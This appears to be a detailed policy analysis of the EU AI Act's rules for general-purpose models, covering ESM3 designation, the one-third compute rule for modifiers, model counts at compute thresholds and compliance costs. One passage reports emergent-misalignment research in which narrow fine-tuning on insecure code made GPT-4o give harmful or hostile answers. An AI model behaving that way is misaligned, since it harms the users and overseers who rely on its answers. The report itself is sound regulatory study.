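ESM3, a family of AI models for designing proteins, is a test case for the limits of designation. A user supplies part of a protein's description, such as a fragment of its sequence or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download for research. Users can use the two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through an online interface with safety filters.

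In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) want the Commission to bring ESM3 into the class, although they conclude that the Act does not currently regulate it meaningfully. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, production and weaponisation. They describe these ratings as subjective and have not measured the effect. They acknowledge that other researchers consider such tools unlikely to increase the real risk.

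The Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, so their legal argument has two stages. They first point out that the Act does not define "significant generality" or specify whether a model can be general within a single field. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structure and describe their function, and many kinds of software can build on it. It also has more than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. If the Commission accepted that ESM3 is general-purpose, it could then apply Annex XIII, which lists biological sequences as a relevant type of input or output. Recital 110 supports the second stage because it includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks.

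The guidelines are the immediate obstacle, because ESM3 does not generate human language, images or video. Qureshi and colleagues believe that it at least meets the compute condition, and write that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But their own figures for that version, 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual approximation. Reaching their total would have taken about 165 passes through the data. The 98-billion-parameter version would need only 2.4 passes, so the total almost certainly belongs to that version.

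This correction matters because they focus on the smallest version, which anyone can run without filters. That version probably fails both conditions of the Commission's test. The largest version passes the compute condition, but its developer already restricts access to it. The Commission could still treat either version as general-purpose under its exception for models that fail the test, if it found that the model could competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

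That finding would be hard to defend. All of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and the Commission regards modelling the weather or physical systems as a narrow set of tasks. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that predicts wind, rain and temperature might count as general-purpose too. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but this is not decisive because the mention also makes sense for a broad language model that can read and write genetic code. The case for designating ESM3 is stronger at the second stage, since Annex XIII refers to the state of the art "for each modality", which suggests comparing a protein model with other protein models. But the state of the art advances, and newer models may have overtaken ESM3, which dates from 2024. That could weigh against designation.

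Designation might also achieve little in practice. The provider could restrict future downloads of the smallest version, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Because ESM3 was on the market before August 2025, the provider would probably have until August 2027 to comply.

Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine designation with a broader test in the guidelines for what counts as a general-purpose model. The Commission could adopt this test on its own. The test could bring in other protein models, such as AlphaFold, but their providers would then have to adopt copyright policies and publish summaries of their training data, neither of which would do much to prevent an attack. Qureshi and colleagues also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. This would require new legislation, but it fits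 the danger better because the Commission could regulate a dangerous protein model without first classifying it as general-purpose.

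## Companies that modify or integrate someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products use a model trained by another developer. They often fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from their own field. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many EU businesses work this way and that those making only small changes should not be "unduly burdened".

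The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model, known as a downstream modifier, becomes a provider itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the modifier's duties to two provisions read together. Under Recital 97, companies can modify or fine-tune models "into new models", and under Article 3(3), anyone who develops a model and places it on the market is a provider. Neither provision distinguishes brief fine-tuning from extensive retraining.

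### From fixed thresholds to one third

In the European Commission's consultation paper, the AI Office proposed the same thresholds for modifiers as for providers changing their own models. It would have presumed that a modifier was a provider if the modification took more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the original model was already classed as a systemic-risk model, it would have presumed that the systemic-risk duties also applied to the modifier above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither threshold depended on the compute used to train the original model.

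Under the final guidelines, the European Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original model. For an original model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the 3 × 10^21 FLOP in the earlier proposal.

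If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not. These are the lowest values that the one-third rule gives for models above 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, so not knowing the original compute never raises the threshold for a modifier of such a model.

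| Original model (FLOP) | Modification (FLOP) | Modifier's status in the draft | Modifier's status in the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^22 | Provider | Probably not a provider |
| 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | Provider | Provider |
| Unknown, not systemic-risk | 4 × 10^22 | Provider | Provider, under the fallback |
| 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Disputed |
| 9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Provider, apparently with systemic-risk duties |
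| 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Probably not a provider |
| 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Provider with systemic-risk duties | Provider with systemic-risk duties |

Some commentators missed how much the threshold changed. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists it as unchanged. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, also describes the draft threshold as a third of the original model's compute. The draft is easy to read this way because it refers to a third of "the training compute threshold for the original model", but the figures in brackets show that the AI Office meant fixed amounts.

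The Commission switched to a relative rule because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 100 billion new tokens takes 6 × 10^20 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 × 10^22 for one with 100 billion. Under the draft, only the company with the larger model would have become a provider. With a relative rule, the number of parameters cancels out of the 6 · P · D formula. A company that modifies a dense model therefore becomes a provider when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the company would need more than 5 trillion.

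This reasoning supports a threshold that rises with the number of parameters, but the Commission's threshold also rises with the amount of data used to train the original model. Suppose two models each have 8 billion parameters, but one was trained on 3 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion. A company that trains one of them on another 2 trillion tokens becomes a provider only if it chose the first. The Commission does not explain why the two cases should differ. As developers train small models on more data, the threshold will keep rising for the companies that adapt them.

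### When a modification takes a model past 10^25 FLOP

The draft would also have applied the systemic-risk duties to some companies that modified a model outside the systemic-risk class. The AI Office would have added the compute for the modification to the compute for the original model. If the total exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have had the duties, provided it knew or should have known the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's systemic risks, because the original developer had no duty to do so.

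The Commission dropped this sum rule from the final guidelines without explaining why. Suppose a company modifies a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, using another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company would have had systemic-risk duties under the draft. It does not meet the final criterion, because the compute used for the modification is only 22% of the compute used to train the original model.

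The compute used to produce reused weights counts towards a model's cumulative total, so the modified model stands at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and seems to belong in the systemic-risk class. However, the one-third criterion suggests that the company that modified it is not its provider. The original developer is not clearly responsible either, because the Commission counts changes as part of a model's lifecycle only if they are made by the provider or on its behalf.

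The Commission could still argue that the modifier is a provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's commentary, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a "rule of thumb". Moving a model into the systemic-risk class is arguably a significant change in systemic risk, whatever share of the compute it took. The modifier could cite the European Commission's *General FAQ*, according to which modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. Given the FAQ and the removal of the sum rule, enforcement is more likely to follow the modifier's reading. But a court would start from the Act, which has no one-third rule, so a cautious company would still notify the Commission.

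A single modification can fall into this gap only if the original model was trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the original took less, any modification large enough to bring the total above 10^25 FLOP also uses more than one third of the original's training compute, which makes the modifier a provider of a model above the threshold.

Chains of modifications are a larger problem. If three companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, an original at 9 × 10^24 FLOP ends up at 2 × 10^25, though no company added more than a third. Hacker and Holweg supported the sum rule because it would have stopped developers from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting the work among several companies. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) adds that the Commission does not say whether successive modifications by the same company count together,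 and advises companies to keep a running total. The Commission should restore the sum rule. The rule would burden few modifiers, since it applied only to those that knew or should have known the original figure.

### What a modifier has to do

For models without systemic risk, recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification. The technical documentation describes only what the company changed, and the copyright policy and the public summary of training content cover only the data it added. A company that trained a model further on court judgments would describe those judgments but not the web pages the original developer used. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

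If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. A modifier that becomes its provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties in Article 55. The AI Office's draft would have required the modifier to assess the whole modified model again, using whatever information was available about the original. The Commission removed that sentence but did not add any limit in its place. Its FAQ is misleading here because it says that significant modifications bring only documentation duties and does not mention this exception.

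Some companies fine-tune a model through the original developer's online interface and never hold the weights. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment of whether the customer or the developer has modified the model, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers might therefore count as the modifier. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under a later AI Office FAQ, operational control over the resulting system is also a factor.

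It is also unclear who must document a modification that stays below one third. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible and recommends that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and indemnities into their licences. That inference is hard to reconcile with the Commission's definition of the lifecycle, which excludes changes by other companies. Holding the original provider responsible would also be unworkable for open-source models, because their developers often do not know who has modified them and could lose their exemption by restricting modification.

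A company's choice of product name might matter as well. Orrick, citing the EU's general guide to product rules, suggests that a licensee becomes the provider if it sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar result by analogy with Article 25, which applies to high-risk AI systems. In their example, a firm called Prompt Company would become a provider by naming its version "PromptCompany-GPT" but could avoid this with an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". If they are right, many companies that sell a fine-tuned model would be providers however far their compute fell below the one-third threshold. The Commission seems to disagree, since it says that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" it makes a significant change.

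A company that is not subject to the duties for models may still have duties for its finished product. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes how repurposing an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use can trigger new requirements. For example, a recruiter that uses a general chatbot to screen applicants could face the rules for high-risk systems without changing the model.

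### How much small modifications change a model

The one-third rule assumes that compute indicates how much a modification changes a model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, and concluded that it needs testing. They propose applying a common modification method to several models in varying amounts and measuring how much each model's behaviour changes. If compute or another simple measure predicted the change well, a regulator could base a threshold on it. They did not run these experiments. They also regard the choice of threshold as a policy decision with no objectively right answer.

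According to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), the work behind this series informed the guidelines, so the Commission probably knew that the evidence was missing. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold only by its "expectation" that a modification of that size will change the model significantly.

A single compute threshold may not suit every kind of modification, for two reasons. First, Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. Second, some modifications take almost no compute. Quantisation, for example, stores a model's parameters with less precision and usually makes the model somewhat worse, and they do not treat compute as a useful measure of this kind of change.

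They also describe ways to measure the change directly. Their preferred method scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. If one modification raises a model by one level in one area, and a second raises it by one level in another, the total change is two levels. This method would therefore detect gradual change from many small modifications, which the one-third rule may miss. Another method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. It is better at finding narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses.

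An ability score can miss the most worrying changes to a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and with them its risk, may change while its abilities stay the same. For example, a model might start complying with requests for help with a cyberattack that it used to refuse, without having gained any new skill.

Very little training can cause such a change. Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. Betley and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. If each example had 500 tokens, the 6,000 examples contained 3 million tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third rule would require more than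 a million times as many.

For an ordinary model, the modifier would only have to describe the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new data. These duties matter most when a company has used a lot of data, which the one-third rule roughly measures. They would do little to prevent harm from a small, malicious modification.

The rule fits the systemic-risk duties less well, because those duties concern danger, and a modification that uses little compute can make a model much more dangerous. The Commission answers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of very large modifications. This implies that the provider should foresee the small ones and cover them in its own risk assessment. That division of work is reasonable when a developer releases a model's weights, since it can fine-tune the model itself and see how easily the safeguards can be removed. But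 it offers no protection when the original model is below the systemic-risk class and nobody has assessed it.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add a short risk review, which they call consequence scanning. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if the review found major new risks. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would usually pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. They would also apply the review when a company changes only the model's instructions or the documents it can look up. The review would catch a larger number of dangerous modifications, but every company that adapts a model would have to do one. People who remove safeguards on purpose are also the least likely to do it honestly.

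Lawmakers could instead place more duties on original developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists options such as requiring them to block fine-tuning that exceeds a set amount of compute or would weaken safeguards. A developer can block fine-tuning on its own servers but can't control how others fine-tune weights it has already published.

### Products built on open Chinese models

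In the final guidelines, the Commission still expected few modifications to exceed the one-third threshold and called the rule "primarily forward-looking". At least one company, Thomson Reuters, may have come close since. Its larger model builds on Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the model's three-week final run used all 368 chips, each with a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, at 20% to 60% utilisation, it took between 3 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

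Whether that exceeds a third of Alibaba's compute depends on how much text Alibaba used. With 15 trillion training tokens, as in the earlier example, the trigger would be about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, in the middle of the estimated range. With 36 trillion tokens, it would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Thomson Reuters would be below it. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate Alibaba's compute, the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply and it would clearly be a provider, as it would have been under the draft. The calculation is also harder because it is unclear how to count text that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

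The consequences would be modest for a model of this kind, because its total compute is far below 10^25 FLOP and the duties would cover only the modification. But the case shows that a company can approach one third of the original model's training compute with a run that cost less than $450,000, so the rule may soon apply to companies that have never trained a large model from scratch.

A company that puts an open Chinese model into a product without changing it much is usually not the model's provider. Offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, so Alibaba would be the provider of Qwen3.5, and a German software firm that used the model would be responsible only for its own product. If the open-source exemption applies, Alibaba does not have to give that firm technical documentation.

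### When the integrator becomes the provider

A developer that supplies a model only outside the EU can still count as its provider under the EU rules. Suppose a Chinese developer supplies a model to an American software company, which builds it into a service and sells the service in Germany. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market, and the Chinese developer is normally its provider even if it has no European customers of its own.

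The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover the model's distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products. If the American company sells its service in Germany anyway, it becomes the model's provider. In the draft, the original developer remained the provider wherever it had supplied the model. The final rule moves the duties in such cases to the company that integrates the model.

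An integrator in this position can have a much heavier burden than a modifier. The limit in recital 109 applies to modifications, but the integrator may not have modified anything, so its duties appear to cover the whole model. It would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it has never seen. The open-source exemption would probably not help, because a licence that bars use in the EU does not allow everyone to use the model freely. For a systemic-risk model, the integrator would also have to meet Article 55. Without the developer's cooperation, it may have no lawful way to sell the product in the EU.

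Tencent, another Chinese developer, has made such an exclusion by releasing Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU. A company that built one of them into a European product would normally breach the licence and also become the provider, so a careful company would choose another model. The rule is more likely to apply to a company that did not read the licence, or that built its product for another market and later began selling it in Europe.

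The Commission does not say whether a sentence in a licence is enough to exclude the EU when anyone there can still download the model. If so, a developer could publish its weights worldwide and leave the EU duties to whoever builds the model into a European product. The Commission could prevent this by also requiring the developer to block downloads from the EU.

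## How many models and developers the thresholds cover

Nobody outside the Commission can say exactly how many models the two thresholds cover, because the leading developers rarely disclose their training compute. The most useful public figures come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI models worldwide. Its counts include models that are not on the EU market, which the Act does not cover, and miss models that attracted little attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list of notable models, warns that the list is not a census.

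### Models above 10^23 FLOP

A dataset that Epoch AI compiled in 2024 contained 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 that might be above the threshold.

Those 126 models probably exceed the threshold too, since Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* defines an unconfirmed model as one whose compute is unknown but likely above 10^23 FLOP. Adding them to the other 201 gives 327, almost the same as the 324 models that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) described in May 2025 as likely to be above the threshold. About 325 is therefore a better estimate for mid-2025 than 201.

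The confirmed count grew by a factor of about 2.5 between the 2024 dataset and July 2025. Similar growth since then would bring it to roughly 500 by late 2026, or about 800 with the unconfirmed models. These estimates could be too high, because some of the earlier growth may be due to better searching. Not all of these models are general-purpose, since the institute counts models of every kind and the Commission's test requires certain types of output.

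There seems to be no count of models above 10^22 FLOP, the threshold in the Commission's draft, but the counts at the other two thresholds allow a rough estimate. In mid-2025 there were about six times as many known models above 10^23 as above 10^25, or about two and a half times as many for each tenfold reduction in compute. If the same ratio holds between 10^23 and 10^22, between 500 and 800 models were above 10^22, and the final threshold of 10^23 excluded at least 300 of them. The true number is probably higher, because small models are less likely to appear in any database.

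### Models above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the latest from mid-2025. It names another 22 that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

| Date | Models at or above 10^25 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About 4 | Epoch AI's list, sorted by release date |
| End of 2024 | About 20 | Epoch AI's list, sorted by release date |
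| Mid-2025 | 33, at most 55 | Epoch AI's list and its 22 uncertain cases |
| End of 2026 | 70 to 100 | Extrapolation |

The lower figure for 2026 is based on the assumption that developers kept releasing about two such models a month, as they did in the first half of 2025. The higher one is the institute's forecast, discussed below. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that "tens of models" would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which fits either figure.

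These totals cover all models ever released, including some that their developers have since withdrawn. The Commission also counts models differently. The institute lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 separately but thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was already on the list, the Commission would probably treat o1 and o3 as later versions of it.

### Estimating compute that developers keep secret

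When a developer discloses a model's size and training data, or the chips used and the training time, Epoch AI calculates compute with much the same methods as the Commission's annex. For Inflection-2, it took the figure from the developer's announcement. For many of the best-known models, it has to estimate compute from test results.

The method uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute. For a model whose compute is undisclosed, it uses each curve to estimate the compute from the model's score on that benchmark, then takes the median of the estimates. Because developers get better performance from the same amount of compute over time, the curves are fitted only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

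The institute tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the curve before estimating it. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both at an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. In the test, the method overestimated Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, from a true 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, and another model, from 6.3 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. A regulator using this method would have wrongly classed both as systemic-risk models.

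The institute does not use benchmarks for reasoning models, which do better on tests partly because they use more computation per answer. It cannot use them for video generators, which lack standard benchmarks, so it compares those models with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It includes OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because users preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had enough chips for a larger training run.

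Ten of the 33 entries are labelled "speculative", including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In its wider database, Epoch AI uses that label for figures that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. But the largest companies are unlikely to have trained their best models of 2025 with less compute than GPT-4, so most of these entries probably belong on the list. The doubtful cases are mainly models from smaller developers, estimated at between 1 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

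### Twelve developers, one of them European

Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers above the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Commentators in 2026 have cited it for both "12", the number of developers, and "more than 30", the number of models. Longterm Wiki, for example, writes that only 12 organisations have trained models above the threshold.

| Home of the developer | Developers, with number of models | Models |
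|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| European Union | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

Fewer than 12 developers probably had duties under Article 55. Inflection's two models are at exactly 10^25 FLOP on these estimates, and the Act's presumption applies only above that. If Aramco, ByteDance and Huawei also kept their models off the EU market, eight developers remain.

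Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is on the list, but no European company was above the 10^25 FLOP threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. Mistral Large was released less than three months later, with training compute estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is shaky because it relies on the reported training cost and a cloud company's prices, but Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral had therefore probably passed the threshold before the Act entered into force.

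### Forecasts

In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI first projects the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other developers' runs will be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010. Finally, it estimates how many notable models developers will publish each year and draws that many from this distribution.

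Most of the published results concern 10^26 FLOP. The first model above that level in the institute's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

| Start of year | Models above 10^26 FLOP, median forecast | Range between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | – |
| 2027 | About 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

In the same forecast's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half. The number of models above 10^26 should therefore trail the number above 10^25 by about that long. Shifting the forecast's 10^26 counts a year and a half earlier gives about 30 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, close to the 33 on the institute's list, and about 100 at the end of 2026.

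The forecast may be somewhat too high. Only two of the 33 models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, so matching the forecast would have required eight more within six months. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Either developers have become more secretive or the largest runs are no longer growing as fast.

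Even so, the threshold is now far below the compute used in the largest training runs. At the end of 2023, it was about a fifth of the compute used to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model at the time. It is now at most a fiftieth of the largest run. Of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate, only six were within a factor of ten of Grok-3, the largest. Many of the others are in a class meant for "the most advanced models" only because their compute exceeded a threshold chosen in 2023.

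### The missing official list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no deadline, and the Commission had apparently not published the list by early December 2026. The AI Office must have some version of the list, because it knew which providers to ask about Article 55.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the Commission also declined in September to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are available in the EU.

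The number of companies that received information requests is a poor substitute for the list. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes more than 30 recipients of questions on safety, security and copyright together. According to Virkkunen, however, that figure applies to the copyright questions, and copyright is a duty at the lower level. The figure is therefore a rough count of the general-purpose model providers that the AI Office had reason to question, not of those that have models with systemic risk.

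A bare list of names probably would not reveal any trade secrets. It would show that each listed model had probably passed 10^25 FLOP, which outsiders already assume about most of the models likely to appear. It would also let customers check whether a supplier has the heavier duties and let competitors point out missing models.

### Open-source models

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model. Providers outside the EU also do not need a representative there. They must all still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because releasing a model openly does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright (Recital 104).

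To qualify, a provider must meet three conditions:

- The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model freely.
- The provider must publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the model's architecture and use.
- It must not charge for the model or otherwise make money from it. Recital 103 counts paid technical support, paid platforms and most uses of customers' personal data as ways of making money, but not the mere act of uploading a model to an open repository.

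The third condition matters most to companies that give their model weights away and also sell access through their own servers. They probably keep the exemption if the free version is complete and the paid service is optional. A company that made users buy support before they could run the model would lose the exemption.

The exemption for open-source models ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. The European Commission describes the duties it lifts as transparency requirements, and an open release already provides much of that transparency. But releasing a very capable model openly does not make it less dangerous, and a developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. This is a good reason to require a risk assessment before release, but a weaker one for restoring the transparency duties. The duty to protect the model against theft also has little point once anyone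 can download it.

| Open-weight model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Exempt from the two documentation duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Alibaba) | 1.5 to 3.7 × 10^24, if trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens | Yes, if it meets the three conditions |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 7.9 × 10^24 | Doubtful, as companies with very many users need a separate licence |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | 1.8 × 10^25 | No, because of its compute |
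| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10^25 | No, because of its compute and a research-only licence |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | No, because of its compute and limits in its licence |

Nemotron is the clearest case of a model that loses the exemption because of compute alone. The threshold makes no difference to the documentation duties for the Mistral and Meta models, because their licences would probably have disqualified them from the exemption anyway.

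Newer open-weight models are often mixtures of experts, whose training compute depends on their active parameters. Alibaba would have had to train Qwen3.5 on about 98 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would reach it with about 42 trillion tokens. Some developers already use 36 trillion for much smaller models, so such a model could fall on either side of the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the number of active parameters and training tokens.

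### What compliance costs

The Future Society's 2023 estimate of about €820,000 per model is still the most detailed public figure for the upper level. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the final Article 55 or for Article 53.

If an engineer and a lawyer each spent three months on the Article 53 duties, at €10,000 a month each, the work would cost €60,000. That is about 5% of the €1.3 million that the chips for a training run at 10^23 FLOP would cost on The Future Society's figures. At 10^22 FLOP, the draft's threshold, the chips would cost about €130,000, and the share would be nearly half. Both shares would be higher on the Commission's lower estimate of training costs. Much of this work takes about as long for a small model as for a large one, so raising the lower threshold tenfold from the draft removed the companies for which compliance would have been most expensive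 relative to their budgets.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds can keep burdens off small companies, because training compute rises with a developer's spending. They warn that this advantage will shrink as computation gets cheaper and less wealthy developers reach the same threshold.

At the upper threshold, this should happen slowly. In Epoch AI's forecast, performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, while spending on the largest run grows about threefold a year. A company that can afford a tenth of a 10^25 FLOP run today would need almost nine years to reach the threshold through cheaper chips alone. Most new entrants to the systemic-risk class will therefore be companies that have raised much more money, and they can afford the duties more easily than a start-up with a fixed budget. Better algorithms don't change this, because they let a company train a better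 model with the same compute without adding to the compute that counts toward the threshold.

### Duties by type of developer

The table assumes that each developer offers its model on the EU market and that the Commission applies its usual criteria.

| Developer | Typical training compute | Duties under Article 53 | Duties under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group with a small research model | Below 10^23 FLOP | None | None |
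| Start-up that fine-tunes another company's model | Less than a third of the original's | None | None |
| Start-up that trains a small language model | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | None, though the draft would have applied all four | None |
| Start-up that sells access to a larger model of its own | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | All four | None |
| Open-weight developer that meets the three conditions | 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | Copyright policy and training summary | None |
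| Open-weight developer with a very large model | Above 10^25 FLOP | All four | All |
| Leading European laboratory, such as Mistral | Above 10^25 FLOP for its largest models | All four | All, for its largest models |
| Largest laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google | Above 10^25 FLOP for several models | All four | All, for several models at once |

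## Requests to raise the 10^25 threshold and the Commission's response

The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law. France asked it to do so in January 2025, and Germany, several experts and industry groups later made similar requests. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP.

### The power to change the threshold

Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. The article gives two examples of developments that might justify a change. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it lets more companies reach 10^25 FLOP, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

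The word "shall" in Article 51(3) suggests a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to the Commission. A government could sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for adopting criteria on hormone-disrupting chemicals. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a similar case over the threshold would be much harder to win.

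Article 97 gives Parliament and the Council three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. They can reject the act but not amend it. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so France and Germany could not block an act on their own. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts at any time. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically, unless one of them opposes the renewal.

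Parliament and the Council must agree on a text to amend the Act itself. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed without an impact assessment, took just over eight months (19 November 2025 to 27 July 2026) because lawmakers wanted it in place before August 2026. A delegated act normally takes three to six months once the Commission has adopted it, so it saves only a few months compared with a fast-tracked law. Its bigger advantage for the Commission is that nobody can use it to bargain over other articles.

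The delegated act would not be enough for every change that critics have suggested.

| Change | Likely legal route |
|---|---|
| A higher or lower threshold | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| Benchmarks in addition to compute | Delegated act under Article 51(3) |
| A threshold that rises by a formula | Probably a delegated act, but Parliament and the Council could not object to each later increase |
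| New criteria in Annex XIII for designating models | Delegated act under Article 52(4) |
| Clearer standards for arguing a model out of the class | Revised guidelines, within the limits of Article 52 |
| A legal right to contest a classification years later | Amendment of the Act |
| No compute threshold at all | Amendment of the Act |

### France and Germany

The French government set out its request in a paper for the Commission dated 20 January 2025. It wanted the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators for systemic-risk models by 2 August 2025, when Chapter V would begin to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). To meet that deadline and leave three months for objections, the Commission would have had to adopt a delegated act by early May.

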